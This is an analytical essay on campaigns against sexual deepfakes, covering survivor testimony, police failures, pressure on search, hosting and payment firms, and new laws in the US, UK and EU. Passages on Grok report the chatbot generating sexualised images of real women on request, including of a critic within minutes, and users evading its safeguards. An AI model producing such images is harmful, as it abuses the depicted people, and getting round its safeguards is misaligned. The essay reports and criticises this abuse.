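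But the exercise contains much more than testimony. University College Cork's *Deepfakes/Real Harms Toolkit* opens with a short video about people who have spoken out, followed by three scenarios "based on real events". In one of them, a family friend called Doug makes sexual videos of the reader's cousin Zoe and insists that they hurt nobody because he keeps them to himself. Zoe finds out, and the reader has to write to Doug and explain why Zoe is upset. The reader is then told that most people think such videos are wrong and that a man in Britain went to prison for making abuse images of children for his own use. Any of these parts could have produced the effect. The questions also make the approved answer obvious, and people may not do what they say they intend to do.

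There is better evidence that the form of a story matters. Dębowska, Chłopecka and colleagues (2026), in *A Survivor's Voice, a Viewer's Heart*, gave 430 young adults either a survivor's account of psychological abuse by a partner, as text, audio or video, or a control version without a personal narrative. The video, in the style of a TED talk, produced the most empathy and made the survivor most likeable. This supports the decision to make a film, though the study was not about deepfakes, and viewers who feel empathy may not go on to support a new law.

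Attempts to raise empathy don't always work either. *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault*, a review of training for students and adolescents, found two trials that measured empathy with rape victims. In one, an unpublished master's thesis, participants scored 0.44 standard deviations lower than the control group immediately after the training. Participants in the other trial scored 0.68 standard deviations higher than the control group six months after the training.

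The people who make the images may be the hardest to persuade. Hamlyn told Smith that men on 4chan showed little recognition of the harm, yet also used the videos to humiliate women. Hearing from Taylor might change the mind of a man who thinks a deepfake is harmless fun, but it may not sway one who wants to hurt her, because he already expects the deepfake to do that.

### What the Taylor Swift episode shows

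Compton said that every US senator began taking the campaign's calls after the Taylor Swift images, which drew millions of views according to *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024). Her remark is weak evidence that testimony works, because she did not credit anything that Swift said. She told Kent that women had previously been afraid and angry on their own, and that Swift's fans brought "a collective rage that helped shift the dial".

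Some research fits her explanation. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a literature review, describes a study of how online audiences reacted to sexual deepfakes. In that study, anger was more strongly associated with stepping in to help than guilt was. If that holds, a campaign may gain more from making people angry together than from making them feel sorry for one person.

Still, the remark is one campaigner's recollection, and "every" is surely an exaggeration. It also concerns access, which falls far short of passing a law. The Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, in July 2024. That November its sponsor, Dick Durbin, was still urging the House of Representatives to pass it, according to the Sexual Violence Prevention Association's report from a summit at the Capitol (SVPA, 2024).

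A survivor who was not famous also got senators' attention. Francesca Mani, whose classmates had seen deepfakes of her and other girls at their New Jersey high school in October 2023, inspired that summit, and Durbin, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar joined her there. The summit happened after the Swift episode, and Mani might not have got the same hearing otherwise. But the White House had invited Taylor and Gibi before the Swift images appeared, which suggests that survivors could reach at least some officials without the attention that episode brought.

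### New abuse for speaking out

Public testimony can make a survivor a target again. In 2021 the broadcaster Jess Davies began filming a BBC documentary on sexual deepfakes, and its safety team warned her that the subject could put her at risk. On New Year's Day 2026 she criticised X's owners over the images its chatbot was producing. Within two minutes of a user's request, the chatbot turned her profile picture into a sexual image, and another user posted three more made with a different app. In *Grok deepfakes*, Davies (2026) calls this a message to women that "This is what happens when you challenge us."

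Others report the same kind of retaliation. Rayo's *We were all Deepfaked* reports that deepfake makers targeted the British MP Jess Asato when she started speaking about the threat of AI. Omny Miranda Martone, who founded the SVPA, also became a victim because of their advocacy. These few cases cannot show how common retaliation is, but all three people spoke under their own names and were targeted with deepfakes for doing so.

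Taylor's disguise is the campaign's best answer to the risk of speaking out. It let her speak at length, with her own expressions, without giving 4chan users a face to attack. An MP or the head of an organisation cannot use it, because much of their influence comes from being publicly known. Compton accepts that risk remains but says that speaking out has "real healing power".

### The burden on the person who tells

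It is hard to judge from *Another Body* whether giving testimony helps survivors heal. Hamlyn believes that making the film was cathartic for Taylor, but says she did not find the resolution she wanted. Taylor had mental health problems, so the directors took sensible precautions. They let her decide when to switch the camera on, and they arranged therapy independent of the production team so that her care would not depend on what she contributed to the film. Compton distinguishes distress that can be part of recovery from new trauma, but admits that funding gaps can halt a production for months or a year and leave contributors waiting.

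Some evidence beyond the film supports her view. In one set of interviews, 26 people who had experienced partner violence described telling their stories as healing and empowering. But people who had bad experiences telling their stories may have been less willing to be interviewed about them.

How speaking out affects a survivor probably depends largely on who is listening. A friend who believes her may relieve her shame, while a sceptical police officer may add to it. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian victims and ten perpetrators. Deepfake victims said they had to prove that the sexual scene never happened, a burden that victims of real images do not have in the same form. The paper also cites earlier evidence that blame and disbelief deepen distress and discourage people from seeking help.

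Jodie, the British survivor whose case helped bring about the creation offence, had that second experience. She identified her best friend as the culprit because he had posted a picture she had sent only to him. Police at the first station she visited told her there was no crime. She told Rodgers that when she later asked to read a statement in court about the effect on her, the police replied that it would upset the culprit's parents. The Metropolitan Police said officers had taken the case seriously and given victims the chance to present their statements. Jodie noted that only four of the 14 victims did.

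### Whose accounts get a hearing

In an experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) varied the race and gender of the victim of a sexual deepfake. Participants thought that men suffered less harm than women, and that Black women suffered less than white or Asian women. A campaign that relies on sympathy may therefore be less persuasive when the survivor who testifies is a man or a Black woman.

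Sex workers face a harsher version of the problem. Ana Ornelas, who also works for a sex workers' rights organisation, drew on 25 victims' accounts for AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat*. Laura, a British sex worker, found a fake picture of herself kissing a celebrity. People asked her what she had expected, since she posted sexual pictures online, and the police said they could do little because AI had made the image. Annie, a sex worker in Poland, had to move after a former girlfriend sent Annie's family fake nudes that showed parts of the neighbourhood, and the images spread online.

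Such people may risk more than embarrassment when they give testimony. Kelly, a refugee in Turkey who had done sex work, feared punishment by the authorities if a blackmailer exposed them. Platforms often ask for identifying information before they remove an image, which creates a similar danger. Ornelas argues that any association with sex work serves to discredit what a victim says.

Compton told GirlTalkHQ that the abuse is never the survivor's fault, "and that includes people who do porn for a living". She also objected that police ask victims whether they act in pornography, as if it mattered. But the campaign's best-known film is about an engineering student, and it draws part of its force from the shock that this could happen to someone who had never made a sexual video. That shock does not help Laura. Women outside the sex trade were blamed too. Friends of Julie, a journalist in Rio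 de Janeiro, told her almost exactly what people had said to Laura.

The range of voices is also limited geographically. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) notes that there is little research on how people experience deepfakes outside the West, where family pressure and taboos can affect whether a woman thinks it is safe to seek help.

### Testimony as evidence: the super-complaint of October 2026

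On 7 October 2026, #NotYourPorn, the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day submitted a super-complaint, a formal complaint about a problem across police forces. The *Super-complaint* combines testimony from more than 100 survivors, including 23 detailed case studies, with data from 39 forces in England and Wales.

In 2025 those forces charged someone in 4.5 per cent of image-based abuse offences, and in some forces the rate was below 1 per cent. The case studies suggest why. Almost 80 per cent of these survivors reported problems with evidence, such as officers who failed to interview a suspect or examine a device. Some had to ask friends or relatives to download and screenshot the images. Ellesha had described much the same failings years earlier. The case studies and the police figures support each other, which makes them stronger evidence than her account alone.

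The complainants compare 569 charges in 2025/26 with almost 25,000 reports to the Revenge Porn Helpline in 2025. But few people who contact the helpline also go to the police, so most of those cases never reached officers who could pursue charges. In the complaint's short survey, 56 per cent of survivors had gone to the police, so their answers help show what happens after a police report but do not represent survivors in general. Of those who had reported, 48 per cent said they would not do so again.

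This kind of testimony avoids some of the film's difficulties. The survivors appear under pseudonyms, no one person has to represent all the others, and the outcome does not depend on whether an audience likes them. Officials also have a set procedure for handling it. *Police super complaints length of investigations into sexual offences* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the police inspectorate, the College of Policing and the Independent Office for Police Conduct decided that the complaint was eligible and then began planning an investigation. But this testimony still leaves out people who never came forward, and a file of case studies is unlikely to stir the public anger that Compton saw after the Swift images.

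The complainants want consistent national guidance, faster investigations and better handling of digital evidence. According to NPCC's *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse*, forces are already working with victims and support organisations to improve investigations, and they expect more people to report. Even with better policing, many survivors would still not get what they most often want, which is to have the images taken down. Only 15 per cent of survey respondents who had gone to the police said that officers took any steps to get the images removed.

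## Holding technology companies responsible instead of victims

A survivor who wants her images taken down usually has to find every copy and report it herself. #MyImageMyChoice wants technology companies to do that work instead, for these reasons:

1. Websites for sexual deepfakes depend on intermediaries, which are companies that do not make the images but help people find, host or pay for them.
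2. These companies can refuse to deal with such websites, and many already have rules that would allow it.
3. Victims cannot police the internet.
4. The duty to act therefore falls on the companies.

The conclusion also depends on the moral premise that a company able to prevent serious harm without giving up much should do so. This is easy to accept for a card network that takes a fee on payments to an abusive site, but harder for an internet provider, which carries whatever its customers open and earns nothing extra from the abuse.

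The usual alternative is to advise women to take their photographs offline. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind the abuse, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian report that schools in Australia and South Korea have let students withdraw their pictures from the yearbook for fear of deepfakes. Women have to give up a lot to follow this advice, and it protects them very little, because an abuser needs only one picture and a woman's friends, employer or sports club may have posted one. A woman who removed every picture of herself would have largely left public life online, which may be what her abuser wanted.

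### What the campaign asks of companies

In its #BlockMrDeepfakes petition, which 58,023 people have signed, My Image My Choice accuses Google, Verizon and Visa of enabling the abuse and profiting from it. The campaign counts more than 9,500 websites that exist for image-based sexual abuse, and wants search engines, internet providers and card companies to "block" them. It points out that these companies already have policies on harmful content, and asks why they don't cover this abuse.

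"Block" here means different things for different companies. A search engine can hide a site from people who don't know its address, and an internet provider can stop its own customers from opening it. A card company can only make the site less profitable.

The campaign's 2024 report, *Deepfake Abuse: Landscape Analysis*, counted 276,149 sexual deepfake videos, a rise of 1,780 per cent since 2019. The 2019 figure of 14,678 comes from Deeptrace, the security firm that later became Sensity. About 4 per cent of Deeptrace's videos were not pornographic, and without them the rise would be roughly 1,860 per cent. But two organisations searching five years apart will not have looked in the same places, so part of the increase may come from more thorough searching.

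A count of published videos also misses much of the abuse, including still images, files shared in private groups, and anything a maker keeps to himself. It may also include the same video more than once if several sites host it.

According to the magazine Happiful, #MyImageMyChoice found that Google drives 68 per cent of traffic to the top 40 websites for deepfake abuse. If so, Google alone could cut off much of their audience, which supports the campaign's case against search engines.

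Nudify websites seem to rely less on search. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and online harm, examined the ten busiest sites in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Between December 2025 and February 2026, 25 per cent of visits came from unpaid search results and 52.5 per cent from people who went straight to the site. Some of those direct visitors must have first found the site through a search, but hiding these sites from search results would probably do more to keep newcomers away than to stop regular users.

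### The end of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, the petition's main target, closed in early May 2025. By late 2023, its videos had more than 1.5 billion views. Its operators announced on the homepage that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and that they had lost too much data to continue, according to Michigan Public's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*.

The site's closure is the best single piece of evidence that intermediaries have the power the campaign attributes to them. The operators had kept the site going through years of criticism, and they gave up when one company stopped serving them. But search engines, internet providers and card companies don't normally store a website's data, so the company that withdrew was probably not one of the kinds named in the petition. The operators did not identify it or explain why it withdrew.

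There is therefore no good basis for crediting #MyImageMyChoice with the site's closure. The petition was about two years old by then. The investigative outlet Bellingcat had reported in January 2025 on the site's links to technology companies, and the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against nonconsensual intimate images, the week before the closure. Any of these could have influenced the provider, as could an ordinary commercial dispute.

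A clearer sign of the law's influence came a year earlier, in April 2024, when MrDeepfakes blocked visitors from Britain. WIRED reported that the block came days after the British government announced that it would criminalise making sexual deepfakes. That fits Compton's view that companies respond once lawmakers commit themselves.

The closure could have removed only a fraction of the material, since the site's 43,000 videos in late 2023 equalled about 16 per cent of the campaign's total for the following year.

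### Whether the pressure lasts

Ding and colleagues sort the technology behind the abuse into 11 kinds. People create the images with training datasets, AI models, and the apps or chatbots that run those models. They spread the images through distribution channels such as social networks, and find tools and images through deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores. Developer platforms host the models, service providers keep the websites running, and payment companies handle the money.

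When one company withdraws, its users can move to another. Many members of the deepfake forum that Reddit closed in 2018 moved to MrDeepfakes, which eventually had over 650,000 users, about seven times as many as the forum. In April 2025 a site for sharing AI models banned models that imitate real people. Ding and colleagues report that users had saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to another site.

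Traffic to nudify tools did not visibly fall after MrDeepfakes closed either. Indicator found that ten leading nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. But those sites make images rather than host a library of videos, so there was little reason to expect the closure to reduce their traffic.

These cases show that some users move elsewhere, but not how many give up. Ding and colleagues say researchers still need to study such knock-on effects.

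Withdrawing services should disrupt nudify sites more if a few companies serve most of the market, and two audits suggest that they do. Indicator examined 85 nudify sites in 2025. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and users could log in to 53 with a Google account. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed 181 sites and found that roughly three-quarters relied on either Cloudflare or Vercel to deliver their pages. It also found that many apparently separate sites had the same operators. The institute does not suggest that the providers know whom they are serving, and it warns that operators can switch providers quickly, so several providers would have to act together.

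Card companies have less power over these sites than the petition implies. They had a lot of power over Pornhub, which removed millions of videos from unverified users within days of losing Visa and Mastercard payments in December 2020. Nudify sites often display card logos too, but when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced payments on 28 of them, card purchases passed through cryptocurrency companies, which makes the seller harder for a card network to identify. At least four of the sites accepted an in-app currency sold through Apple's or Google's store.

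App stores have responded to pressure, though slowly. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found 55 nudify apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, and both companies removed dozens after press coverage. The institute could still find such apps easily in March, but no longer found them when it repeated the searches in June.

Meta's record is worse. It sued one nudify company in June 2025, yet Indicator later counted at least 9,156 adverts for 11 nudify tools that had run on Facebook and Instagram since 10 September.

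### Grok and a company's own product

The campaign's argument was about companies that help abusive websites run by others. Grok's case is different, because Elon Musk's company xAI developed the chatbot and built it into X, where Grok posted images directly in public replies. At the height of the scandal, in December 2025 and January 2026, Grok was producing over 6,700 images an hour, according to a Bloomberg report that Ding and colleagues cite.

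Responsibility is easier to assign to xAI than to a hosting firm, which may not know what a customer's website does. xAI could see what its own chatbot, Grok, was posting and could change it. The company restricted image-making on X to paying users on 9 January 2026, although free users could still use it on Grok's website and app. Five days later it added safeguards against "undressing" edits.

The institute found over 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 in which people asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January. In March, when Grok seemed to have stopped complying, there were about 15,000. No action against the fringe sites had produced such a quick result, though some of the December images were still on X in late March.

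Intermediaries may also have helped. Advocates had asked Apple to drop Grok from its app store, and NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to do so. The UK government credits its own public criticism for the removal of the function. Because so many parties were pressing xAI at once, it is impossible to tell which of them persuaded the company.

The company has since begun suing users who it alleges evade its safeguards, according to MPR News's *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Those users share the blame, but suing them also draws attention away from the company that built the tool.

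### Whom the laws burden

The Take It Down Act requires a platform to remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, but the victim has to find the image and send the request. If the platform does nothing, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which explains the procedure in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

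The FTC began enforcing this rule on 19 May 2026 and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation. Its most visible step so far has been to send letters warning 12 companies that offer nudify tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for removal requests. The Act does not ban the tools themselves, so a company could address that complaint by adding a request process and still offer its tool.

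Most American state laws target individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states, enacted by early May 2026, and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies or developers. Those in California and New York, like the federal Act, concern removal from platforms and websites. Tennessee's makes it an offence to produce software designed for making such images. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator that someone has used for abuse if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards. A purpose-built nudify tool that nobody has used yet might therefore be illegal in Tennessee but not in Arkansas.

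British law now covers both platforms and toolmakers. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence for companies as well as individuals to make or supply a nudify tool, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). Platforms and search engines must also deal with a reported image within 48 hours. Platforms that fail to do so could be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, as UKTN reported in *New law requires tech firms to take down non-consensual images* (2026).

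The government described the 48-hour duty as "putting the onus where it belongs", on technology firms, which is almost exactly the campaign's argument. Yet platforms only have to act once someone reports an image, and the lawyer Hanna Basha pointed out in IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* that many victims cannot find where to send a report. A planned register of known images could relieve victims of more work, since the aim is for one report to remove an image from many platforms. It is too early to judge the results, as the official text of Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still contained provisions in August 2026 that had not come into force.

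The European Union's ban on nudify tools applies from 2 December 2026 and does not depend on a victim's report. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (wording quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A company that supplies a general-purpose system must have reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent such images, and must correct reported misuse. The law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* that a business using somebody else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such images.

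A day after the EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though one day is too short to judge the ban. More seriously, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

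Minnesota's law also works without a victim's report. From 1 August 2026 it prohibited companies from letting people use their websites or software to "nudify" pictures of identifiable people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, with the US Justice Department's support. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that he wrote that the harm was "undisputed" and faulted xAI for waiting so long to ask for emergency relief. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues.

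### Free speech and mistaken removals

Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law at Techdirt, thinks nudify apps deserve public contempt but calls Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad". In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), he compares the law with the state's older one against sharing private sexual images. Minnesota's supreme court upheld the older law in 2020 because it covered only intentional sharing without consent and made exceptions for purposes such as journalism and medical treatment. The new law's central ban, as Ding and colleagues quote it, does not mention consent, so it could apply even when a woman alters a photograph of herself. The EU rule avoids this problem by allowing images the person has explicitly agreed to.

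Civil-liberties groups have a different objection to the Take It Down Act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argued that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline would delete material before checking it, often with automated filters that also catch lawful material. It also warned that the Act lacked safeguards against requests made in bad faith. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' advocacy group that had campaigned for years to make this abuse a federal crime, shared the worry about misuse.

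Basha would shorten the deadline because every hour an image stays online adds to the harm. She has a point about speed, since a platform can restore a lawful picture removed by mistake but cannot recall copies of an intimate one. The experiment on X, where only copyright reports got fake nudes removed, also suggests that companies move faster when the law gives them a reason to. Congress could still curb bad-faith requests with a penalty for knowingly false reports and a quick appeal, which would protect lawful speech without slowing the first removal.

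Payment companies pose another problem because they can restrict lawful speech even when no law requires it. In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop handling payments for stores that sold games about rape and incest. Steam, the largest store for PC games, removed many titles. Itch.io, a smaller store for independent developers, hid all its adult games from search, including many unrelated to the complaint. It began restoring free ones about a week later.

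Mastercard denied requiring any restrictions. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that payment firms had cited Mastercard's rule against sales that could damage its brand. Developers lost income, and no company would accept responsibility for the decision.

The campaign has a good answer to part of this. The games showed invented characters, but sexual deepfakes show real people who did not consent, so a card company can refuse to serve people who sell them without judging anyone's taste in fiction. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment firms to refuse service to sellers the firms knew were dealing in nonconsensual deepfakes or the tools for making them.

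But the attorneys general also wanted the firms to search for such sellers themselves. A company that fears blame for missing one may drop lawful adult businesses too. The American Civil Liberties Union complained to the FTC in 2023 that Mastercard's rules for adult websites were already depriving sex workers of lawful income.

McGlynn prefers that search engines down-rank websites rather than delist them. Down-ranking moves a website below other pages instead of removing it from the results, so a mistaken decision does less damage. Google announced in July 2024 that it would rank explicit fakes lower, and said its changes that year had reduced people's exposure to such images by more than 70 per cent in searches for explicit fakes of a named person. A year later, the attorneys general complained that searches for tools to make these images still led people directly to nudify apps and to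 articles ranking the best ones.
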